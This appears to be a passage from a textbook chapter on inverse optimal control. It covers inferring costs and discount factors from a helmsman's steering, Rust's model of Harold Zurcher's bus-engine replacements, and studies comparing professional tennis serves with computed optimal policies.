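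His cost in each period is qx² + u², where q measures how much he minds being off course compared with the effort of steering. His discount factor is γ = 0.9.

Try a cost-to-go of the form J\*(x) = px² + c. Putting it into the Bellman equation gives

px² + c = min over u of [ qx² + u² + γ( p(1.2x + u)² + pσ² + c ) ]

The gusts contribute only the term pσ², because the product of w with everything else averages to zero. This term does not depend on u, so it cannot affect his choice. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −kx, with

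k = 1.2γp / (1 + γp), or equivalently p = k / (γ(1.2 − k))

Comparing the x² terms on the two sides then gives p = q + 1.2k, and therefore

q = k / (γ(1.2 − k)) − 1.2k

Equating the constant terms gives c = γpσ²/(1 − γ). For a gain of 0.6, p is 1.11 and q is 0.39. If the gusts have variance 1, then c = 10, so a helmsman who is one degree off course expects a total cost of 11.1, mostly from future gusts. Doubling the variance doubles c but leaves the gain k at 0.6. The observer can therefore infer q without knowing the variance, and the helmsman can steer optimally without knowing it.

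With γ = 0.9, only gains between about 0.274 and 1.2 are optimal for some positive q. Gains of 0.25 and 1.3 also stabilise the boat. Ignoring gusts, the first multiplies the deviation by 0.95 each period and the second by −0.1. But neither is optimal for any positive q, because in each case another gain gives smaller deviations and takes less effort.

At a gain of 1.3, the helmsman overcorrects and pushes the boat past its course. With a gain of 1.2, he would steer less and end up closer to the course on average. At 0.25, he corrects too little. If he starts one degree off course and there are no gusts, his discounted effort is 0.333, compared with 0.329 at a gain of 0.274. The weaker gain takes more effort in total because the deviation lasts longer and he has to keep correcting it.

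For k = 0.25 the formula gives q = −0.0076, which would mean that he likes being off course. Even this does not explain his behaviour, because he could do better by leaving the rudder alone. The squared deviation would then grow by a factor of 1.44 each period, which more than outweighs a discount factor of 0.9, so his total reward would have no limit. The negative q satisfies the Bellman equation, but the resulting px² + c is not the lowest attainable cost. This can happen because the costs in this problem are unbounded.

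### Patience and cost

All of this assumed that the observer knew γ. The table gives the q that makes each gain optimal at two discount factors.

| Gain k | Deviation multiplied by | q if γ = 0.9 | q if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.10 | none | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | none | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.36 | 8.80 |
| 1.30 | −0.10 | none | none |

A gain of 0.6 is consistent with both a patient helmsman who minds deviations a little (q = 0.39) and an impatient one who minds them three times as much (q = 1.28). The patient helmsman corrects mainly to avoid trouble later, while the impatient one corrects because he dislikes being off course today. An observer could not tell them apart by watching them longer on this boat, however precisely he measured k.

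The two helmsmen would choose different gains on a boat whose deviation halved by itself each period instead of growing by 20 per cent. The patient one would choose about 0.15 and the impatient one about 0.20. A forecast of how someone will act in new conditions can therefore depend on the assumed γ, even if every candidate value fits the old data equally well. Estimating γ requires data from conditions that differ in this way.

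The gain of 0.25 cannot be explained as optimal at γ = 0.9, but it can at any γ below about 0.877. Even a gain of 0.1, which lets the deviation grow by 10 per cent a period, is optimal at γ = 0.5 for q = 0.06. Discounting affects the choice of gain in the same way as multiplying both the growth factor and the effect of each correction by √γ. At γ = 0.5, the growth factor of 1.2 becomes 0.85 and a correction of one degree counts as only 0.71 of a degree, so the helmsman acts as if the boat were returning to its course by itself and the rudder were weaker than it is.

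An observer therefore can't assume that optimal behaviour keeps a system stable, or that more patience always helps. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable example in which the optimal law stabilises the system when γ is below 0.02 or above 0.12, but not in between.

### Allowing more costs

A gain of 1.3 is not optimal for any positive q at any discount factor. This looks like a clear refutation, but it depends on the form of the cost. Suppose the observer allows a term in which the deviation multiplies the correction, and at γ = 0.9 tries

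13.94x² + 4.4xu + u²

This cost is positive unless x and u are both zero, so it isn't the trivial cost that is zero everywhere. The lowest attainable cost-to-go is 10x² plus a constant, and the optimal rule is exactly u = −1.3x. The middle term is negative whenever the helmsman steers against the deviation, so the cost gives him some reward for correcting as well as for the result. A helmsman might have such a cost if he wanted the captain to see him working.

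In *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) proved a general version for undiscounted problems in discrete time. If the cost may include products of state and action, *every* linear law that stabilises the system is optimal for infinitely many positive-definite quadratic costs, meaning costs that are positive unless the state and action are both zero. This was useful to them because they wanted to take a controller that engineers had already tuned, find a cost that reproduces it, and use that cost in a planner that also respects limits on the state and the controls.

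If the observer allows any cost, the rule u = −kx can be optimal even when it doesn't stabilise the system. The cost (u + kx)² is zero whenever the agent follows the rule and positive otherwise, so it makes any k optimal. Assuming this cost amounts to claiming that the agent wants to do what he does, so finding such a cost does little to test whether a person optimises. Obermayer and Muckler warned in 1965 that a suitable loss function could make any control system optimal, including an unstable one.

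The observer can therefore refute optimality only by restricting the permitted costs. In the machine example, the observer had to use outside information to fix the value of the replacement cost. For the helmsman, a weaker restriction is enough, since the observer only has to rule out the product term and can leave q free. But the reason for ruling it out must come from something other than the behaviour, such as knowing that the crew's only costs are fuel and lost time.

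The restriction also has to cover beliefs. If the helmsman thinks deviations grow by 50 per cent a period instead of 20, a gain of 1.3 is optimal given that belief, at γ = 0.9 with q = 5.27 and no product term. So a gain of 1.3 shows only that he is not minimising this kind of cost with correct beliefs.

### Early work on human operators

Obermayer and Muckler applied the inverse problem to people. Working at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation under a NASA contract, they studied manual tracking, in which a person watches an error on a display and moves a control to cancel it. McRuer and Krendel had written in 1957 that the human operator optimises "to some internal criterion", but admitted that they would find it hard to say what that criterion was.

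Earlier studies had judged people against a criterion chosen in advance. Obermayer and Muckler report that Roig, in 1962, compared a person with linear controllers that minimised root-mean-square error. The person scored about as well as a controller with tight limits on its output, but the two moved differently over time, so their similar scores were not evidence that they followed the same policy.

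Obermayer and Muckler took linear models that others had fitted to people's tracking and computed the costs that would make them optimal. They left out the reaction delay because they did not consider it part of the person's attempt to track well. They also fixed the weight on the control at 1 and allowed only squares of the state variables, not their products, because a control law does not give enough equations to determine every weight.

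In the simplest tasks, this gives the formula Q = K(K + 2d) from above. If people had one fixed criterion, Q should stay the same when the signal they are tracking changes. In Elkind's data, Q ranged from about 7 to 507. Obermayer and Muckler were still somewhat encouraged by an earlier report by Elkind and Forgie that the product of an operator's gain and bandwidth (the range of frequencies the operator responds to) stays roughly constant. This product is K in Obermayer and Muckler's model, and a constant K implies a roughly constant Q when K is large compared with d. But a 70-fold range in Q is hard to reconcile with a single criterion, and Obermayer and Muckler called the data inconclusive.

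In more complicated tasks, some weights came out negative. In all eight conditions from one data set, the weight on the third state variable was below zero, as if the operators had wanted more of that error. They may not have been optimising. Obermayer and Muckler pointed out that an operator who minimised the absolute error instead of its square might also look non-optimal by their method. The fitted models might also have left out something the operators responded to. In one case, adding a moderate response to a missing state variable removed the problem.

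The experiments could not show which explanation was right. Most conditions had a single subject, and subjects were told only vaguely to minimise error, so they may have pursued different goals. Researchers who now apply inverse control to human movement have far better data and can model delays and noise, but they still have to decide which costs to allow.

### Which costs share one law

Even if the observations don't rule out optimality, the observer may still not know which cost the agent has. In the helmsman's problem without the product term, each k corresponds to one q once γ is known. With more state variables, the gains no longer determine a single cost. For example, with six state variables and one control, the law has six gains, but a quadratic cost on the state has 21 weights, six for the squares and 15 for the products.

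The shape of the cost is easier to determine. In *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, Yokoyama (1969) looked for all the costs for which a given law is optimal, assuming that the cost of control is quadratic and the cost of the state is a polynomial. He showed that for a controllable linear system with a linear law, any nonnegative cost must also be quadratic in the state. Under these assumptions, a helmsman who always corrects in strict proportion to the deviation can't be minimising a cost of x⁴, which penalises small deviations very little and large ones heavily. In *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, Casti (1980) used dynamic programming to derive conditions under which two criteria, not necessarily quadratic, yield the same law.

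Stronger assumptions can make the cost unique. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, study an agent that chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Its cost of control is a standard measure of the distance between these probabilities and those of the uncontrolled system. Because this cost is fixed in advance, the policy determines both the cost of each state and the cost-to-go. They acknowledge that a critic might object that this is not the problem one wanted to solve. The uniqueness comes from the assumed cost of control, so it is only as credible as that assumption.

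*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) examines exactly how much has to be assumed, and gives a number that can be computed for a restricted class of quadratic costs. If the number is positive, only one cost in the class fits noiseless optimal behaviour.

More data can't always make up for weaker assumptions. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) considers an agent that plans a few periods ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. Even an observer who knows all the quadratic weights cannot recover the linear cost terms if those on both the state and the action are unknown. With n state variables and m controls, there are n + m unknowns but at most m independent equations, and further observations repeat the same equations. For example,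 if a boat keeps settling one degree to port, the helmsman may prefer that heading, or he may find it tiring to push the rudder the other way.

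## Inferring a bus manager's costs by assuming he optimises

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine, much like the owner of the worn machine. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, assumed that Zurcher minimised expected discounted cost, and inferred the costs behind ten years of his decisions. Unlike the imaginary owner and helmsman, who followed their rules exactly, Zurcher did not always treat buses with the same mileage alike, so Rust had to account for this irregularity before he could infer any costs.

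### The buses and the decision

Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust estimated his model on 8,156 monthly decisions for the 104 newest buses, including 60 engine replacements. Across the whole fleet, the engines Zurcher replaced had lasted about five years and more than 200,000 miles on average.

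If one part fails in an engine with few miles on it, the company can repair that part. In an engine with many miles, other parts will probably fail soon, so it may be cheaper to install an engine rebuilt in the company's workshop. Replacing an engine cost $9,499 on the newer buses, bought between 1979 and 1983, and $7,513 on those bought in 1975. Yet Zurcher replaced engines on the 1979 buses 57,600 miles earlier, on average, than on the 1975 buses. If he was minimising costs, running costs must have risen faster with mileage on the newer buses.

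In Rust's model, the state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. A 1975 bus stays in the same step from one month to the next with probability 0.39, moves up one step with probability 0.60 and moves up two with probability 0.01. If Zurcher replaces the engine, he pays R and the mileage resets to zero. If he keeps it, he pays a running cost c(x), which consists of maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus his estimate of what breakdowns cost the company in towing, repairs and lost goodwill.

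Rust had no records of running costs or breakdowns, so he inferred c(x) from the manager's decisions. Since only differences in cost affect the choice, he set c(0) to zero. In his main version c(x) = θx, which leaves two unknown costs, R and θ.

### Why a fixed threshold cannot fit the records

If mileage is the only state variable and running costs rise with it, the optimal policy is to replace the engine once mileage reaches a threshold, as it was for the machine with n grades of wear. In the records, however, mileage at replacement ranges from about 82,000 to 387,000. No fixed threshold fits that range, even if Rust allows a different one for each type of bus.

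An optimal policy gives a definite action in each state, apart from ties, so a single month in which Zurcher acts differently refutes the model. An analyst could add a random error to the predicted action, but Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the analyst would be assuming both that Zurcher optimises and that he randomly departs from the optimum.

Rust instead assumed that Zurcher saw things the records leave out. Each month, each action has a *shock*, an extra gain or loss that Zurcher knows before he chooses but the analyst never sees. Keeping the engine is less attractive if a part has broken, and more attractive if the driver reports that the bus is running smoothly. Replacement is less attractive when every service bay is occupied, and more attractive when rebuilt engines are piling up in stock. Zurcher's policy is still a definite rule, but an analyst who sees only the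 mileage can predict only the probability of each action.

### From shocks to choice probabilities

Rewards are easier to work with here, so let r(x, keep) = −c(x) and r(x, replace) = −R. Let Q(x, a) be the value of action a before adding its shock ε(a), assuming optimal choices afterwards. Zurcher takes the action with the larger total Q(x, a) + ε(a).

Rust assumed that the shocks are independent draws from an *extreme-value distribution*, also called a Gumbel distribution. The probability that a shock is at most z is

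F(z) = exp( −e^(−z/σ − 0.577) )

where σ sets the size of the shocks and the constant 0.577 makes their average zero. This distribution is convenient because the larger of the two totals has a distribution of the same shape. The larger total is at most z only if both totals are, so we multiply their probabilities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives

F(z − Q(x, keep)) × F(z − Q(x, replace)) = F(z − V(x))

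V(x) = σ log( e^(Q(x, keep)/σ) + e^(Q(x, replace)/σ) )

The larger total therefore has the same distribution as a single shock plus V(x), and its average is V(x), the value of being at mileage x before the month's shocks are known.

The choice probabilities follow from the same calculation. For action a to win with a total of z, its own total must equal z and the other must be smaller. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives the density of the larger total at z, times a fraction that does not depend on z. That fraction is the probability of choosing a:

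π(a | x) = e^(Q(x, a)/σ) / ( e^(Q(x, keep)/σ) + e^(Q(x, replace)/σ) )

This is the softmax policy, which economists call the multinomial logit. Machine-learning researchers also derive it by assuming that the agent prefers randomness, measured by entropy, but Zurcher has no such preference in Rust's model.

To find the Q values, Rust needed one more assumption. Once the mileage is known, this month's shocks must give no information about next month's shocks or mileage. The future then depends only on mileage, and

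Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, a) V(x′)

Together with the formula for V, this is the *smoothed Bellman equation*. Its right-hand side is again a contraction, so it has exactly one solution. As σ shrinks to zero, V(x) approaches the larger of the two Q values, and the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

With γ = 0.9 and a replacement cost of 6, the owner of the worn machine always replaces it if there are no shocks. If shocks with σ = 0.1 affect the choice, he replaces a worn machine in 99.7 per cent of periods, and with σ = 1 in only 52 per cent. His expected cost from the worn state also falls, from 14.24 to 12.68, because he can replace the machine when it is convenient.

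The assumption about next month's shocks is doubtful for buses, since a fault that Zurcher decides to live with may still be there a month later. Rust tested the assumption by checking whether last month's decision helps to predict this month's at a given mileage, which it should not do if the assumption holds. He found no strong evidence that it did for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but he did find such evidence for the newer buses (p = 0.004), and thought lasting differences between individual buses might explain it.

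### Solving the problem inside the search

An analyst can now ask which costs make Zurcher's actual decisions most probable. No formula gives the answer, because the choice probabilities depend on Q, and Q has to be computed from the costs. Rust's *nested fixed point algorithm* solves the whole control problem again for every set of costs it tries:

1. Estimate the mileage probabilities from the odometer readings.
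2. Pick trial values of R and θ.
3. Solve the smoothed Bellman equation for those values.
4. Compute the softmax probability of each decision that Zurcher made, and multiply these probabilities to get the *likelihood* of the record.
5. Adjust R and θ to raise the likelihood and go back to step 3, until no change raises it further.

Suppose an observer knows that σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and sees the machine's owner replace it in 30 of 100 periods in which it is worn. With a trial cost of R = 6, the model predicts 52 replacements. Raising R lowers the prediction, which reaches 30 at R = 8.13, so the observer takes 8.13 as the estimate. When the owner always replaced his machine, the observer could infer only an upper limit on R. With shocks, the observer can infer a single value from the frequency of replacement, but only by assuming a distribution for the shocks.

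Step 3 takes a lot of computation. Rust set γ at 0.9999 a month, so ordinary value iteration could need 69,000 rounds to cut its error by a factor of a thousand. He used Newton's method instead, which amounts to policy iteration, and solved the 90 equations in about a minute on an IBM PC. One evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes.

Later methods avoid much of this work. In one that Rawat and Rust describe, Hotz and Miller estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data and use them to compute the values, so they don't have to solve the control problem for every trial cost. Estimating the probabilities first adds noise, which makes the cost estimates less precise. Aguirregabiria and Mira repeat the procedure with updated probabilities. If it converges, it gives the same estimates as maximising the likelihood of the choices with Rust's algorithm.

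### The estimated costs

We can infer costs from the choices only in units of σ, because doubling every cost and the size of the shocks would leave the choice probabilities unchanged. Rust converted his estimates into dollars by matching the estimated R to the replacement cost in Zurcher's accounts. The table shows his estimates for two discount factors, converted in the same way.

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
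|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost in the accounts | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles, γ = 0.9999 | $3.91 | $1.71 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles, γ = 0 | $126 | $70 |

Rust reported $3.75 for the newer buses, slightly less than his estimates imply. With γ = 0.9999, running costs rise more than twice as fast on the newer buses, which would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines sooner even though replacement cost more. But the figures are imprecise, since the standard error of θ is 37 per cent of the estimate for the newer buses and 28 per cent for the 1975 buses.

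Mileage also explains only part of Zurcher's timing. Each action's monthly shock has a standard deviation of about $1,000, while a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs only about $235 a month more to run than one with a new engine. In the model, then, the decision to replace an engine in any given month depends largely on things Rust could not observe.

Rust also tried other shapes for the running cost, and a statistical test could not reject any of those he estimated. They differed mainly at very high mileages, for which he had few observations. The chance of replacement fell after 350,000 miles with a quadratic cost function, but rose steeply after 300,000 with a cubic one. So Rust asked Zurcher which curve looked most like his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the curves from the linear and square-root cost functions, which flatten out at 7 or 8 per cent a month, and said that maintenance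 costs rise very slowly with mileage. An old engine that has had many repairs contains many new parts, so it does not suddenly fall apart.

For the 1975 buses, the fitted model predicts engine replacement at 287,892 miles on average, but the actual average was 257,336. Part of the gap arises because the records end before Zurcher replaced the engines of five buses that had each run more than 310,000 miles.

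### Did Zurcher look ahead?

A manager with γ = 0 replaces an engine only when doing so is cheaper this month, after allowing for the shocks. Rust estimated the costs with γ = 0 and again with γ = 0.9999, and the fit was better with γ = 0.9999. If γ were zero, an improvement at least as large as the one for the 1975 buses would arise by chance about one time in twenty (p = 0.053). For the newer buses, p was 0.029.

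When Rust pooled all the buses, the test statistic was 12.78, which gives p = 0.00035, although the paper prints 0.0035. He concluded that the data "clearly reject" the short-sighted model. But pooling assumes that both groups have the same costs, an assumption he had already rejected overwhelmingly. If each group has its own costs and the two share one discount factor, their test statistics add up to 8.51, and p is about 0.004.

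Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the data from the original files and found p = 0.078 for the 1975 buses. A revised version of the paper (Ferrall 2023) replaced this figure, though people still cite it as a correction. Ferrall traced the discrepancy to a rounding error in the original program, which put the mileage one step too high in months when Zurcher replaced an engine. With the error corrected, p is 0.052 for the 1975 buses, 0.029 for the newer ones and 0.0003 for all buses together. The correction barely affects the test because it changes the fit of both versions of the model by about the same amount.

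The result depends much more on the assumed shape of the running cost. Rust reported how well each shape fitted at both discount factors, and his figures give the following p-values for the hypothesis that γ = 0.

| Assumed running cost | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic (rises steeply at the end) | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Square root | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Quadratic | 0.52 | 0.39 |
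| Cubic | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Any function of mileage | 1 | 1 |

Rust regarded the linear and square-root versions as equally good, but the square-root version gives no significant evidence of foresight in either group at the 5 per cent level. When he allowed any function of mileage, the two discount factors fitted the data exactly equally well.

The dollar figures are better evidence that Zurcher looked ahead. If he had ignored the future, a newer bus with 300,000 miles would have to cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, and a new engine cost $9,499. Rust called this increase implausibly large, and it contradicts what Zurcher told him. So the case that Zurcher looked ahead depends mostly on knowing what buses cost to run, and that knowledge does not come from his choices.

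### Why patience is hard to infer

The machine's owner replaces in 30 per cent of worn periods. If σ = 1, his behaviour perfectly fits R = 8.13 at γ = 0.9, R = 4.22 at γ = 0.5 and R = 2.85 at γ = 0, so we cannot infer R from his behaviour alone.

Rust found the same trade-off in the bus data. A higher replacement cost and a lower γ both make Zurcher wait longer. Changing γ from 0.9999 to 0.98 made almost no difference to the fit or to the estimated costs, although these values correspond to annual interest rates of about 0.1 and 27 per cent. When Rust estimated γ too, it drifted towards 1. He suspected that this was due to rounding errors, or that Zurcher was minimising long-run average cost, which discounted cost comes to resemble as γ approaches 1.

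This follows from a general theorem. Given any γ, an analyst can set the reward of one action to zero in every state and solve for rewards of the other actions that reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. Without further restrictions, choices therefore contain no information about γ and cannot refute the model. Researchers often just assume a value for γ, such as 0.95.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) examines a restriction that many applied researchers had used informally. The analyst looks for two situations in which an action has the same reward now but different consequences later. If the agent behaves differently in the two, he must care about the future. One example is an American drug insurance plan in which patients paid 25 per cent of the cost until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and all of it after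 that. A patient who looks ahead would cut back as the limit approached, while the price was still the same, whereas a short-sighted patient would cut back only on reaching it.

The method is easiest to follow in a problem like Zurcher's. Replacing an engine resets the mileage, so the value of replacing is the same number W at every mileage. The softmax formula then gives V(x) = W − σ log π(replace | x). If we put this into the equation for keeping the engine and subtract the results for two mileages with the same running cost, then W, σ and the running cost all cancel:

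difference in log odds of keeping = γ × difference in E[ −log π(replace | x′) ]

Here x′ is next month's mileage if the manager keeps the engine. The analyst can measure everything in this equation except γ. Suppose a warranty lapses at 200,000 miles, so that running costs are the same at 150,000 and 195,000 miles but will soon rise for the bus at 195,000. The manager replaces 1 per cent of engines at 150,000 miles and 3.4 per cent at 195,000. A month later, he replaces 1 per cent of the engines he kept in the first group and 4 per cent in the second. The log odds of keeping an engine in the first month differ by 1.25 between the groups, and the expected term differs by 1.39, so γ is 1.25/1.39, or 0.90.

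Outside such renewal problems, one restriction may leave several possible discount factors. In an example with three states, Abbring and Daljord find that discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices, because the agent could care little about a large difference in the future or a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord prove that only finitely many values can remain if the analyst excludes those very close to 1. An agent who gives extra weight to the present has two discount parameters, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying them takes at least two such restrictions.

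These restrictions also make the model testable. If the manager had replaced engines less often just before the warranty lapsed, even though the replacement rate was about to rise, the equation would require a negative γ. The analyst would then have to give up either the assumption that the manager optimises or the claim that running costs were equal. Rust had no two mileages with equal running costs, because he assumed that these costs always rise with mileage.

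### The case for assuming that he optimises

Economists can use this method without claiming that Zurcher solved a Bellman equation. Milton Friedman gave the classic *as-if* defence in 1953. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion, and we can use those equations to predict his shots even though he has never seen the equations. Rust made a similar case for Zurcher. People in laboratory experiments often have little time to learn and little reason to care, but Zurcher had more than 20 years of experience in bus maintenance and presumably wanted to keep his job. He had plenty of time to notice if he was replacing engines much too early or too late.

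Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical summary of past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people who optimise change their rules of action when conditions change. Their preferences are more likely to stay the same. An analyst who knows those preferences can therefore predict behaviour under the new conditions by solving the control problem again, as Gillingham and colleagues did for the Danish car tax.

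Engine prices had hardly changed during Zurcher's ten years, so a regression of replacements on prices could not show how he would respond to a large change. But Rust could change R in the fitted model, solve it again and trace out a whole demand curve for engines. Some direct evidence suggests that such forecasts can work. Rawat and Rust report that Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of this kind on the control group of a field experiment, and that it accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change.

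But Rust's demand curve also shows how much a forecast depends on the analyst's assumptions. His models with γ = 0 and γ = 0.9999 predict the same number of replacements at the actual parts price of $4,343. At other prices their predictions differ considerably, and demand responds much more strongly to price when the manager is short-sighted (γ = 0). Lucas's argument gives a reason to want to know Zurcher's preferences, but an analyst still can't infer them from choices that don't reveal them.

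The as-if defence has a similar limit. Stahl (2015), in *Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules*, proves that any behavioural rule is nearly optimal for some dynamic programming problem. The analyst therefore has to restrict what Zurcher's costs and beliefs could be before testing the claim that he acts as if he optimises, as with the helmsman. Friedman's billiard player is easier to judge because his goal is known and everyone can see whether the ball goes in.

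Rust later became sceptical of the general assumption that people optimise, and in 2019 he called unbounded rationality "empirically untenable". He and Rawat have since argued that people cannot be perfect optimisers, because a program such as AlphaZero can beat every human at chess. They add that researchers have done little to adapt these methods to people who optimise imperfectly.

Rust's version of Zurcher's problem has only 90 mileage steps and two actions, so he might still be an exception, but his real problem was much larger. Buses had to share service bays, and he also chose which routes the older ones ran. Even tracking the mileage of all 162 buses together would take more than 10³¹⁶ states. If he did well, he probably used a simpler rule than the optimal policy.

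The records give little evidence against such a rule. With γ = 0, Rust's linear model reduces to a logistic curve in which the log odds of replacement rise linearly with mileage. A manager could follow that curve by habit without minimising anything. For the 1975 buses, Zurcher's decisions are about 6.5 times as probable under the forward-looking model as under this curve, but less than twice as probable if the curve uses the square root of mileage instead. Data on the company's actual spending on each bus would allow a much stronger test, because an analyst could compute the optimal policy without using Zurcher's choices and then compare it with them.

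## Tennis serves compared with the computed optimum

Professional tennis allows a more direct test of optimality than Zurcher's records did. The server presumably wants to win the game, so an observer can treat the reward as known. A game lasts only a few minutes, so the observer can ignore discounting. Records of past matches show how often each kind of serve succeeds. The observer can then solve the Bellman equation and check whether experts follow the optimal policy.

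In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) compared the serves of some of the best players in history with the computed optimum and concluded that the players could win many more games by serving differently. Earlier studies, including a much larger one, had found that top men play almost exactly as theory predicts.

### The service game as a control problem

One player serves throughout a game. To win it, a player needs at least four points and a lead of two. The server has two attempts at each serve and loses the point if both miss. He serves alternately from the right and left sides of the court.

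Anderson and colleagues define the state as the score, whether the serve is a first or second attempt, and the directions of the last two first serves, which gives 298 states. They include past directions because a server may be more accurate when he repeats a movement, and a receiver may return a serve better after just seeing a similar one. They call these effects "muscle memory". The action is the direction of the serve, which can go to the receiver's left, to his right or at his body.

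As in the chess match, the only reward is for winning, so the value V of a state is the server's chance of winning from there if he serves optimally. The value of a first serve in direction d is

Q(s, d) = p_in × [ p_win V(point won) + (1 − p_win) V(point lost) ] + (1 − p_in) V(second serve)

Here p_in is the probability that the serve lands in, and p_win is the probability that the server then wins the point. Both can depend on the state and the direction. On a second serve, a miss loses the point, so V(point lost) replaces V(second serve) in the last term.

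The score can return to deuce (40–40) any number of times, so the calculation starts there. Let V(deuce) be the server's chance of winning the game from deuce. If the server wins each point with probability 0.65, then V(deuce) = 0.65² + 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 × V(deuce), which gives 0.775. The solution is unique because the game has some chance of ending within every two points, which has the same effect as discounting. Working backwards from deuce gives the values at the other scores. At 40–30, for example, the server's chance of winning the game is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.775 = 0.921.

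Small advantages on each point add up over a game. If a server raises the share of points he wins from 50 to 55 per cent, the share of games he wins rises from 50 to 62.3 per cent.

The receiver also makes choices, such as where to stand and which serve to expect, but the data do not record them. Anderson and colleagues treat the receiver's behaviour as part of the system the server faces, which is valid only if the success probabilities are stable. When they compared different multi-year periods, they could not reject stability for any of the ten pairs of players they studied most closely.

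### Why every direction should win equally often

Suppose serves to the left win 70 per cent of points and serves to the right win 60 per cent. The server should serve left more often, and the receiver should guard that side more closely, which lowers the win rate on the left and raises it on the right. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is the best reply to the other's, so neither can gain by changing it. Here that requires the two win rates to be equal. If both players randomise over all the directions in equilibrium, the action values are equal in every state, so an observer can test for equilibrium by comparing win rates.

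In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders used about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches to compare win rates on first serves to the left and right, separately for each server and side of the court. They could not reject the hypothesis that the two rates were equal. They also found that servers switched direction more often than chance would produce, which they regarded as evidence against equilibrium.

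Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the test on nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. Their test has a random element, so they ran it many times and reported how often the p-value fell below 0.05. This never happened for men's first serves and almost never for their second serves. For women, it happened in 45 per cent of runs for first serves and 16 per cent for second serves. When they divided the women's matches by the receiver's ranking, they found no such evidence against equilibrium for higher-ranked receivers but clearly rejected it for lower-ranked ones.

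They split the data by the receiver's ranking because the receiver's play determines whether the server's win rates are equal. Equal rates are evidence that receivers defend well, but only weak evidence that servers choose well, because a server loses nothing by choosing badly when the receiver has made every direction equally good. If the rates are unequal, however, the server could win more points by choosing differently.

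### Why the tests disagree

Anderson and colleagues used records from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers log professional matches shot by shot. Their main analysis covers hard-court matches between six men who have all been ranked first in the world. They usually had only 100 to 200 service games for each server and receiver, far too few to estimate every probability in every state separately. They therefore used a model with 44 parameters, 12 for the choice of direction and 32 for the success of the serves.

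Statistical tests rejected equal point-winning rates for nine of the ten pairs. Tests of the chance of winning the whole game, made at six selected scores, rejected equality for six of the ten pairs.

Unlike the two earlier studies, they included serves at the body and allowed success to depend on previous serves. Suppose, for example, that a serve wins 70 per cent of points if it repeats the previous direction and 60 per cent if it doesn't. If the server repeats half the time, serves to the left and right both win 65 per cent overall, and a test that ignores the previous serve would detect no mistake. But he could win 70 per cent by always repeating, at least until the receiver noticed.

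Most of the disagreement seems to come from including muscle memory in the model. When Anderson and colleagues removed it, they rejected equal point-winning rates for only two of the ten pairs. Players' choices of direction clearly depend on their earlier serves in nine of the ten pairs, but the evidence that muscle memory affects the success of serves is weak. For success, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favours the model without muscle memory in all ten pairs. Anderson and colleagues suggest that receivers may shift position and so cancel the effect. If receivers do this, the server has no such effect to exploit, and the test without muscle memory is more relevant.

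### The estimated gains

Anderson and colleagues then solved the Bellman equation using the estimated success probabilities, including muscle memory. The table gives the server's percentage chance of winning a service game, with standard errors for the current figures in brackets. The p-values are for the hypothesis that the best policy offers no gain.

| Server and receiver | Current policy | Best policy for each point | Best policy for the game | p-value |
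|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 82.9 (2.3) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 0.002 |
| Nadal to Federer | 80.7 (2.3) | 88.4 | 88.4 | 0.014 |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8 (2.0) | 87.0 | 87.7 | 0.024 |
| Djokovic to Federer | 78.1 (2.3) | 86.3 | 86.9 | 0.002 |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2 (3.4) | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0004 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 84.8 (2.3) | 92.7 | 93.7 | 0.0001 |
| Djokovic to Murray | 79.2 (2.9) | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0.0002 |
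| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7 (3.6) | 86.0 | 86.9 | 0.001 |
| Sampras to Agassi | 86.6 (2.4) | 94.9 | 94.9 | 0.003 |
| Agassi to Sampras | 85.9 (2.4) | 93.5 | 93.6 | 0.040 |

A server loses at most one percentage point by thinking only about the current point. Winning a point always improves his chance of winning the game, so looking further ahead helps only if the current serve affects how well later serves work.

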